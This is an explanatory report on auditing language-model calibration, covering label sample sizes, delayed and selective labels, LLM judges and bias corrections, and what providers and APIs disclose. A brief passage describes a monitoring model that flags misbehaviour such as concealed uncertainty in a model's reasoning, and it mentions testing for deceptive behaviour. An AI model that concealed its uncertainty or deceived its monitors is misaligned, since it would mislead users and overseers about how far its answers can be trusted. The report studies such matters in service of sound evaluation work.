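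Wang overestimates how many labels are needed to audit ten groups, because the calculation counts the same labels several times. Wang's figure is 1.25 million, assuming that the smallest group is 5 per cent of the population, the error rate is 5 per cent and the precision is 0.02. That is more than the roughly 707,000 labelled images in three public chest X-ray collections, and Wang concludes that an audit of this kind under the EU AI Act is infeasible with current data. By the same formula, each group needs 6,250 labels. A random sample of 125,000 gives the smallest group about that many and the larger groups more, so there is no need to multiply by the number of groups.

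### What gets harder as models improve

The floor falls with the error rate, so more accurate models are easier to audit in absolute terms. With $L = 1$ and the number of questions in MMLU, the floor is 0.022 at an error rate of 16 per cent and 0.011 at 2 per cent. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives a similar result for the squared ECE, whose sampling bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 per cent.

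As the error rate falls, the uncertainty grows relative to it. A floor of 0.022 is about a seventh of an error rate of 16 per cent, but 0.011 is more than half of an error rate of 2 per cent. This matters to an operator who has promised customers no more than one error in a thousand, but one who loses a fixed amount with every error cares about the absolute uncertainty instead.

Wang gives the number of labels for a relative audit both as $1/\varepsilon$ and as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the paper considers two different tasks. In one, the auditor tests for a gap of size $\delta$ at a known confidence. The chance error $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ must be no larger than $\delta$, so

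$$m \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta^2}, \quad \text{which is } \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ when } \delta = \varepsilon.$$

In the other, the auditor measures the average gap over all confidences without knowing its direction at any of them. Now $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$ must be no larger than $\delta$, so

$$m \approx \frac{L\varepsilon}{\delta^3}, \quad \text{which is } \frac{L}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ when } \delta = \varepsilon.$$

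At an error rate of 1 per cent and $L = 1$, the results are 100 and 10,000 labels, which are again only orders of magnitude. To tell 97 from 99 per cent, the first formula gives between 25 and 75 labels, depending on which error rate is used, but the actual test needs about 240. Still, $1/\varepsilon$ is a useful warning, because 100 labels at an error rate of 1 per cent contain one error on average, and 37 per cent of such samples contain none.

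### Choosing which cases to label

Wang argues that an auditor can avoid the cube root by choosing the confidence levels at which to label cases. The auditor uses half of the labels at many evenly spaced levels to find whether confidence is too high or too low at each, and the other half to measure the size of the gaps. Once the directions are known, chance errors at different levels can cancel, and the total error falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which does not depend on $L$. For 10,000 labels, an error rate of 16 per cent and $L = 2.5$, Wang reports a gain of about five times, though the paper's formula gives 8.5.

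The proof assumes without justification that the difference between accuracy and confidence can't stay close to zero over a wide range. $L$ only limits how fast the difference changes, so a model could be overconfident by one point everywhere. In the same example, the method would use 625 levels with eight labels at each. By the paper's criterion, eight labels are too few to show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident if the difference is smaller than about 0.28.

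The MMLU experiment is inconclusive. With 2,000 labels, the method measured the three models' ECE with an average error of 0.008 to 0.009. But all three models were overconfident at almost every confidence level, so subtracting accuracy from average confidence in a random sample of the same size would have been about as accurate.

Labelling cases near the decision threshold is a simpler way to choose them, and it clearly helps. An operator who acts on answers with confidence above 0.9 can label answers just above and below 0.9, where a gap between confidence and accuracy would change the decision.

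### Chains of components

Wang also applies the smoothness constant to agents and other systems that pass the output of one component to the next. If each of $K$ components can magnify a change in its input by a factor of up to $L$, the whole chain can magnify it by up to $L^K$. The number of labels in the second formula is proportional to the smoothness constant, so Wang concludes that an agent with ten steps and $L = 2$ needs 1,024 times as many labels as a single model.

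But $L^K$ is an upper limit on the chain's sensitivity, so it can't prove that the chain needs that many labels. The paper acknowledges that components that dampen changes make the system smoother. In a test where one language model passed its output to another on MMLU, the estimated constant rose by a factor of 2.16, from 1.41 to 3.05. This is weak evidence of an increase, because the interval for the single model ran from 1.13 to 3.02. Retrieval and tool use can change an output abruptly, which makes $L$ infinite, and the formula then gives no answer.

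An auditor can avoid the problem by treating the whole agent as one predictor, with one confidence and one label per task. The auditor then needs about 240 labelled tasks, however many steps each one takes, to check whether tasks with a confidence of 0.99 succeed 99 per cent of the time rather than 97 per cent.

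## Who decides whether a deployed model's answer was correct?

The sample sizes in the last section apply only if someone can tell which answers were right. People who build benchmarks can, because they choose questions whose answers they already know, but customers mostly ask about things they don't know. The operator of a deployed model therefore has to wait for an outcome, count complaints, pay people to review answers, or have another language model review them. Labels from any of these sources can make the calibration estimate wrong, even with a large sample.

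### Outcomes that arrive late

Events eventually show whether some predictions were correct. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a bank can assume after several days that it knows which card payments were fraudulent, because customers have had time to react. Insurance claims take months to years, and clinical outcomes can take years.

Delays like these can make an alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. An alarm was set to go off if the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell by more than 5 per cent. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after the classifier began to degrade, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulated period.

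The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 0.80 confidence and 800 are right. If half of the errors are discovered within a month, but customers confirm only a tenth of the right answers in that time, the operator has labels for 100 errors and 80 right answers, an apparent accuracy of 44 per cent. The operator can avoid this by scoring only answers old enough that nearly all their outcomes are known, but the result then describes the model as it was when it gave those answers.

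### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant. Statisticians call such outcomes *selective labels*. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only cases that turn out well. The observed data then contain no failures, and training on them can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

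Correctness is particularly hard to judge in medicine, where treatment decisions can affect the outcome being predicted. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or another fatal condition intervened. If a model gives a patient a low chance of recovery and doctors then withdraw treatment, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. With 57 per cent of the outcomes unknown, the true recovery rate could lie anywhere in a range 57 percentage points wide.

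Shen and colleagues used estimates from three to five experts for each patient whose outcome was unknown, and treated those estimates as opinions rather than outcomes. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could still give the other patients substantially different probabilities, and an audit limited to known outcomes would miss that difference.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

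If the operator of a language model sends only low-confidence answers to a reviewer, the operator gets selective labels, meaning that the reviewer judges the correctness of those answers and no others.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 6,800 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.60 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 800 | 0 |

On the reviewed answers, the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and both are 60 per cent. But most of the errors are among the answers that nobody checked, where the model's confidence is 95 per cent and its accuracy is 85 per cent.

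Reviewing a random 200 of the 8,000 high-confidence answers would reveal this and add only a tenth to the work. About 170 would be correct, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy would be roughly 80 to 90 per cent, which excludes an accuracy of 95 per cent. The estimated ECE would then be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

To estimate overall accuracy, the operator must also weight the reviewed answers. Each of the 200 counts as 40 answers, and each low-confidence answer counts as one. The weighted accuracy is the true 80 per cent, whereas the unweighted share of right answers among all 2,200 reviewed is 62 per cent. Weighting works because the operator knows each answer's chance of review, but it can't correct for a group with no chance of review. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that a system that requests its own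 labels can identify the selected cases before the labels arrive, but if an outside process supplies the labels, the system can identify each case only when its label arrives.

Missing outcomes are also easier to fill in for a deployed model than in lending. A reviewer can check an answer that nobody has acted on, but a bank would have to lend to some rejected applicants to learn whether they would repay.

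### What complaints leave out

Complaints are easy to collect, but users don't complain about most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude identified failures in 63 per cent of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79 per cent of these failures and a clear sign in 12 per cent, and the rest were mixed. In one of the most common types, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

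If users complain less often about confident errors, accuracy estimated from complaints can lead to the opposite conclusion from an audit. Suppose that in the example above, users complain about 5 per cent of the errors made at 0.95 confidence and 40 per cent of those made at 0.60. An operator who counts every answer that drew no complaint as correct would measure accuracies of 99 and 84 per cent. The model would look underconfident at both levels, although it is overconfident at 0.95 and calibrated at 0.60.

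The 79 per cent figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94 per cent of Claude's failure labels, but both models worked from the same summaries of signals in the conversations, and no user confirmed the failures. In 63 per cent of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so could not object in the chat. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 per cent.

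Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Most failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers.

### Answers that are partly right

Reviewers need a rule for labeling long answers. If nine of an answer's ten factual claims are true, the answer is wrong under a rule that requires all of them to be true, right under a rule that requires most of them to be true, and gets a label of 0.9 under a rule that uses the share of true claims. Hu and colleagues describe splitting long responses into claims, and note that the reliability of such methods depends on how the auditor defines the target.

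The confidence and the label must refer to the same thing, whether that is a single claim or the whole answer. If each of ten claims independently has a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10} = 0.60$. A confidence of 0.95 is calibrated for each claim but 0.35 too high for the whole answer. Some of the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed read a percentage as the share of the answer that was accurate. An operator who shows users a number should therefore explain whether it is that share or the chance that the whole answer is correct.

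Splitting an answer into claims also yields less information than the same number of independent claims would, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Ten claims from each of 100 answers give about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 357 independent claims if the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2. Checking each claim can also miss omissions, since advice about a drug can leave out a dangerous interaction without containing a false claim.

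People disagree even about short answers. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people judge the same answers from one model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two scored 0.88 for trivia questions and 0.75 for ambiguous ones.

### A language model as the judge

Human review is slow, so researchers usually automate the judging. Ilia and Aziz examined 67 papers on the uncertainty of generated text and found that 91 per cent used an automated judge, most often another language model. Only 23 per cent of those papers checked the judge against human labels.

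Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that a judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy of a group of answers is $a$, the judge accepts a share

$$\tilde a = q_1 a + (1-q_0)(1-a).$$

If a judge accepts 98 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, answers with a true accuracy of $a$ have a measured accuracy of $0.30 + 0.68a$. A group of answers with 0.80 confidence and a true accuracy of 0.70 then has a measured accuracy of 0.776, so the gap between confidence and accuracy appears to be 0.024 instead of 0.10.

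This judge overstates any accuracy below 93.75 per cent and understates any above it. A group of answers that is 99 per cent correct appears to be 97.3 per cent correct. A model perfectly calibrated at 99 per cent confidence would therefore seem to make nearly three times as many errors as its confidence implies.

Solving the equation for the true accuracy gives the correction:

$$a = \frac{\tilde a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.776 - 0.30}{0.68} = 0.70.$$

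Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval. The judge's two rates have to come from answers that people have labelled, $m_1$ of them right and $m_0$ wrong. With $n$ further answers that only the judge has assessed, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

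$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{\tilde a(1-\tilde a)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + a^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The judge may add little precision. Suppose people label 200 answers from the group, 140 right and 60 wrong, and the judge assesses another 1,000. The corrected accuracy has a 95 per cent interval of ±0.068. Using only the 200 human labels gives a slightly narrower interval of ±0.064.

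Even with unlimited judged answers, a judge that is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85 per cent of the time for this correction to beat human labels alone. If the model's accuracy is 90 per cent, the judge must be correct about 93 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

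### When the correction fails

A weak judge makes the denominator $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ small, which magnifies every error in the numerator. The correction also fails if the judge's error rates come from answers unlike those in the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows both effects on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

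In a calibration audit, a judge may miss more errors at some confidence levels than at others, because it may share mistakes with the model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. A widespread misconception is likely to make the model confident in a wrong answer and lead the judge to accept it, so the judge may miss more errors at high confidence.

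Of the 8,000 answers given at 0.95 confidence, 85 per cent are right. Suppose the judge accepts 98 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong answers overall, but 70 per cent of the wrong answers in this group. The group's apparent accuracy is then 0.98 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.938. Correcting it with the overall rate of 30 per cent gives (0.938 − 0.30)/0.68, which is again 0.938. Even after correction, the gap between confidence and accuracy appears to be 0.012 instead of 0.10.

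A second judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, a specialized decision model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text with errors that GPT models generally fail to recognize. An operator who already uses the best available model can't find a better one to judge it, and a less accurate judge also marks some correct answers wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, better models lost marks for being right where that model was wrong.

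Judge errors also distort AUROC. If they are unrelated to confidence, they pull it towards 0.5:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{judge}} - 0.5 = (v_1 + v_0 - 1)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5),$$

where $v_1$ is the share of accepted answers that are right and $v_0$ the share of rejected answers that are wrong. With the 98 and 30 per cent judge, the AUROC of 0.685 in the first section would appear as 0.653. The better a signal is, the more it loses. This may explain part of what Ilia and Aziz found when they compared seven confidence signals. For one model, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels and lost 0.11 with good judges, while the worst lost 0.07 from 0.69.

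Under poor judges, however, some of the worst confidence signals looked much better than they were, which judging errors unrelated to the signals can't explain. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, trace one such distortion to answer length. The product of token probabilities is lower for long answers, and some measures of word overlap with a reference answer also mark long answers as wrong, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Language-model judges were the least affected by length and agreed best with people.

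### Many machine labels and a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines both kinds of label without estimating the judge's two error rates. People label a random sample of $m$ answers that the judge has also assessed, and the auditor subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall acceptance rate:

$$\hat a = \tilde a - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\tilde y_j - y_j),$$

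where $\tilde y_j$ is the judge's label and $y_j$ the human one. Suppose the judge accepts 776 of 1,000 answers. In a separate sample of 200, it accepts 155 and people accept 140, an average error of 0.075. The estimate is 0.776 − 0.075 = 0.701.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size and gives its variance. For this group, the interval is ±0.051, about as wide as 316 human labels alone would give. Shared mistakes don't bias the result if the auditor draws a separate random sample at each confidence level. In the group at 0.95, the judge would accept about 94 per cent of the sampled answers, people would accept about 85 per cent, and the method would subtract the difference.

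Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same population as the judged answers. If the labels date from when the group's accuracy was 0.90, the judge's average error on them is 0.012, and subtracting that from 0.776 gives 0.764 instead of 0.70. The correction based on error rates would still give 0.70 as long as those rates hadn't changed, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Prediction-powered inference seems the better choice for an audit that can draw a fresh random sample.

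The gain in precision isn't guaranteed. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), the method ranked models on three benchmarks with human labels for 5 per cent of the answers, and its intervals covered the true ranks 89 to 95 per cent of the time. But *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tested judges against workers' ratings of AI responses, found that adding the judges' predictions typically left the estimates as variable as those from human ratings alone and widened the intervals. Fiedler recommends a refinement called PPI++, which gives a poor judge less weight. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

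An auditor who knows a judge's error rates only roughly can still bound the model's true accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on these rates into the estimate. If the judge accepts 98 per cent of right answers and between 20 and 40 per cent of wrong ones, an apparent accuracy of 0.776 means a true accuracy between 0.65 and 0.74, so a confidence of 0.80 is too high.

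### Why an audit needs some labels

Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method can measure calibration without correctness labels. The proof compares two possible worlds in which a model gives the same answers to the same questions, always with 0.80 confidence, and has identical activations and repeated samples. In the first world, 80 per cent of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0, while in the second all are wrong, so the ECE is 0.80.

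A method without labels has the same data in both worlds and must return the same estimate $v$. Its two errors add up to at least the distance between the true values:

$$|v - 0| + |v - 0.80| \ge 0.80.$$

At least one of the errors is therefore 0.40 or more, no matter how many answers the method uses. Wang gives the general bound as 0.5, but that holds only when confidence and accuracy differ by 1, as when a model is completely certain and always wrong.

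Wang concludes that self-evaluation provides no information about calibration, and that the same limit applies to any judge that sees only questions and answers. This conclusion is too strong, because the proof lets correctness change while the question and answer stay the same. The answer to 7 × 8 is always 56, and a judge that can multiply has evidence about which answers are right. If a judge is known to accept 30 per cent of wrong answers and it accepts 77.6 per cent of this model's, then the model's answers are almost certainly not all wrong. But the 30 per cent figure came from human labels. The theorem shows that a judge's verdicts can't prove calibration without other evidence of how they relate to the truth.

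### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled traffic

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without labelling any of them. They assume something about the new cases, usually how they relate to older, labelled ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that such an assumption is unavoidable, because different kinds of change between the old and new cases can produce the same unlabelled data but imply different accuracies.

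| Method | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Accuracy equals mean confidence on the new cases | The model is calibrated on them |
| Difference of confidence | Old accuracy plus the change in mean confidence | Overconfidence hasn't changed |
| Reweighting by input | Old labelled cases, weighted to match the new mix of inputs | The same input has the same chance of each outcome as before |
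| Reweighting by class | Old labelled cases, weighted to match the new class frequencies | Cases within each class look the same as before |
| Agreement | Accuracy predicted from how often several models agree | Agreement rises and falls with accuracy |
| Auxiliary task | Accuracy on a second task with known answers | Accuracy on the two tasks moves together |
| Extrapolation | Missing outcomes predicted from cases with known ones | Cases with the same recorded features have the same chances, whatever the decision |

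*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) reviews methods based on confidence, agreement and auxiliary tasks. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses extrapolation for cases like rejected loan applicants. Both kinds of reweighting can also apply to calibration. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) assumes that only the inputs have changed, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) assumes that only the class frequencies have. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class frequencies and a few input features to change together.

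Suppose a model was right on 90 per cent of simple questions and 60 per cent of complex ones when the two were equally common. If complex questions now make up 80 per cent of the traffic, reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66. The estimate is wrong if the complex questions have also become harder.

Average confidence can't be used to audit calibration, because using it to estimate accuracy assumes that the model is calibrated. For the thousand answers in the first section, it would give an estimate of 0.865, while the true accuracy is 0.81. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that a widely used open-source method of this kind typically overestimates performance once calibration has deteriorated.

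Difference of confidence assumes only that a model is equally overconfident on labelled and unlabelled questions, but the hard-easy effect violates even that assumption. In tests by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 93.1 per cent of the reading questions correctly, and its average confidence was 6.2 points higher on the logic puzzles. An operator with labels only for the reading questions would add the two figures and estimate an accuracy of 99.3 per cent on the puzzles. The actual accuracy was 36.1 per cent, and labels for a dozen puzzles would have been enough to show that the estimate was far too high.

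## What do providers disclose, and what can an outside auditor measure?

To measure calibration, an auditor needs the model's confidences as well as good correctness labels. Anyone can compute every signal described in the second section if the model is open, but the provider of a commercial model decides which signals customers can see. Providers themselves publish very few calibration results.

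### What the model reports contain

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. The reports for all nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none included calibration results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included them in 2023, but reports on later releases did not. The review is illustrative, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

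Newer reports look similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is over 200 pages long, and its table of contents lists no calibration evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists reasoning, coding, tool use, images, languages and long documents among the areas tested. Providers do publish figures on wrong answers, which are easy to mistake for calibration results.

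Anthropic, for example, tested Mythos 5.1 on closed-book factual questions and graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones was 0.57. This score does not measure calibration. A model could get it by answering 70 of 100 questions correctly and 13 incorrectly, and abstaining on 17. Its score would be the same whether it stated a confidence of 0.84 for each of its 83 answers, which would be almost perfectly calibrated, or 0.99, which would be overconfident by about 15 percentage points.

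The score gives some information about when the model abstains. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, for nearly the same net score. On balance, the extra answers were therefore right about half the time, which is close to that threshold. But this comparison covers only one threshold, and doesn't show whether answers given with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 95 per cent of the time.

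OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two error rates on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model: the share of new responses with any error and the share that repeat the flagged error. Neither rate takes the model's confidence into account, so they don't measure calibration. OpenAI warns that both are much higher than the error rates in ordinary use because the conversations were chosen for being difficult.

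A separate test in the same document comes closer to measuring calibration. A monitoring model read Astra's reasoning on internal programming tasks and flagged misbehaviour. It raised flags in categories that included concealed uncertainty less often than it did for the previous model. This is evidence of more candid replies, but an auditor would need Astra's confidence and the outcome for each task to measure calibration.

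The word "calibrated" can mislead in a system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as describing the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This judgment came from an exercise in which expert teams found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were, not from a comparison of probabilities with outcomes.

### A column for calibration

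Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that researchers report a calibration score with every benchmark result, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that paper reviewers treat a missing score like missing training settings. They argue that convention is the main obstacle, since most benchmarks already define what counts as correct and researchers can ask almost any model for its confidence. In machine translation, researchers already build systems that estimate a translation's quality without a reference text, but they seldom report those estimates alongside the usual quality scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider their proposals compatible with the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose.

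The proposal is sensible, and the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam shows that it is practical. The Brier score would suit such a column better than ECE, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. The developer would also need to state which confidence signal it used. A file with the confidence and correctness label for each question would be better still, because anyone could use it to compute any of the measures in this field. The file would not need to reveal the questions.

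### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not mention calibration, so a provider could declare a calibration metric or only the share of correct outputs.

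In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organizations to demonstrate that their systems are valid and reliable. The framework's discussion of accuracy gives false-positive and false-negative rates as examples of measures but does not mention calibration. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists "confabulation" as a risk and defines it as confidently stated false content.

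The rules for the most capable general-purpose models focus instead on systemic risks. Anthropic describes its framework for complying with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice as a set of protocols for assessing and reducing such risks. A model that gives customers answers with 95 per cent confidence when only 80 per cent of them are right would not obviously count as a systemic risk.

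### Which APIs return token probabilities

In July 2025, Google added token probabilities to the Gemini API on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and promoted them as a measure of confidence. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) shows developers how to accept a classification only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90 per cent. Dong doesn't suggest checking how often the accepted classifications are right.

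Google has since withdrawn logprobs from newer Gemini models. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug or a decision, and was told that the API was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

Whether an OpenAI model returns token probabilities depends on whether it is using reasoning. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer had used token probabilities to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents but had to stop after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that no reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview. Some later models can run with reasoning switched off, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained token probabilities that way, though not reliably.

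| Model | Token probabilities through the API |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives per token |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Yes, with at least five alternatives |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, reasoning off | For the chosen token; requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | The same at first; a later request for 20 alternatives succeeded |

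These users' tests and forum replies can go out of date quickly. The developer who started the GPT-5.2 thread wrote that the same request had worked until a few days earlier, but another user could not reproduce the fault. Neither forum discussion establishes whether GPT-6 or Gemini 4 returns token probabilities. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers run GPT-6 Astra without reasoning, so if the API still doesn't return token probabilities whenever a model reasons, Astra's customers won't get them. Anthropic's API offered no token probabilities in 2025. An auditor can check any current model with a single request and should record the date of the result.

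Stated confidence remains available wherever customers can read the model's text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that it matters most in use, because people and downstream software see the text and not the probabilities behind it. Without token probabilities, an auditor can still check the confidence stated to users but can't find out whether a better signal was available.

### What token probabilities leave out

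An API that returns token probabilities usually returns a short list for each position. In Dong's example, a model classifies a hesitant restaurant review and the API returns three logprobs: −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". The probabilities are 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which add up to 0.990. The remaining 0.01 belongs to tokens outside the list.

A remainder that small hardly matters, but a shorter list can leave a signal undetermined. The model in the second section gave "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, so P(True) is 0.75 after dividing by their sum. If the API returns only the chosen token, the auditor sees 0.60 for "True" and knows only that "False" has at most 0.40, so P(True) could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1. If "True" had the same probability in another case, but the API returned a longer list that omitted "False" and whose least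 likely entry had a probability of 0.02, "False" could have at most 0.02 and P(True) would be between 0.97 and 1.

One forum user speculates that OpenAI altered the probabilities of earlier models before returning them, to hide information about special tokens. An auditor can test the returned probabilities by repeating a request. If the API samples from the unaltered distribution, a first token with a reported probability of 0.70 should come up in about 70 of 100 runs. Even if the probabilities were altered, a calibration audit can use them as returned, since a customer would use them in that form.

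Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem. The probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write first:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

An API that returned probabilities for the final answer would give only $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the one reasoning text the model happened to write. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's reasoning texts lead to answer A and 30 per cent to B, and the model then writes the answer it has reached with a probability of 0.99. A customer would see 0.99 in every case, although the probability of getting A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696.

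Ma and colleagues got lower calibration errors from the token probabilities of a reasoning model's whole output than from those of the answer alone. To use the whole output, an auditor would need the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, or at least their average, and a provider that hides the reasoning is unlikely to publish them. Providers' refusal to return token probabilities for reasoning models is therefore less of a loss than it first appears, because an auditor would probably get only the less useful answer probabilities.

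### Changes under the same name

The same request can produce different answers, partly because the model samples tokens at random. Some variation can remain even when the auditor turns that randomness off. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which they add and round numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

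The provider can also change the model. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for models already on the market may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. An audit from March may therefore not describe the model that customers use in September, even if the product name is the same. Published results can change as well. OpenAI corrected the health results in the GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after publishing it because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration.

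An auditor can detect such changes without correctness labels by rerunning a fixed set of questions. Suppose two runs of 400 questions on the same day differ on 40 answers. If a run a month later differs from the first on 80, the increase is far larger than chance would explain, so something in the system has changed. The auditor then needs labels to check whether calibration has changed too.

Using the same questions each time also makes changes in accuracy easier to measure. With a new random sample of 400 questions at each date and an accuracy near 80 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the change is about ±5.5 percentage points. If the auditor reuses the same questions and one answer in ten switches between right and wrong, the interval is about ±3.1 points. The auditor should keep the questions private, since a developer could otherwise train on them.

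### When the product is not the API model

The results of an audit through the API may not apply to the provider's chatbot, which adds a system prompt, safety filters and sometimes a second model. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. OpenAI tested for deceptive behaviour without the standard prompt that all its products include. Neither company was measuring calibration, but Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much the text before an answer can change a confidence score.

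A model's behaviour can also depend on who is using it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies separate rules to users it believes are under 18. An auditor with one ordinary account therefore sees only how the model responds to adults who haven't been flagged.

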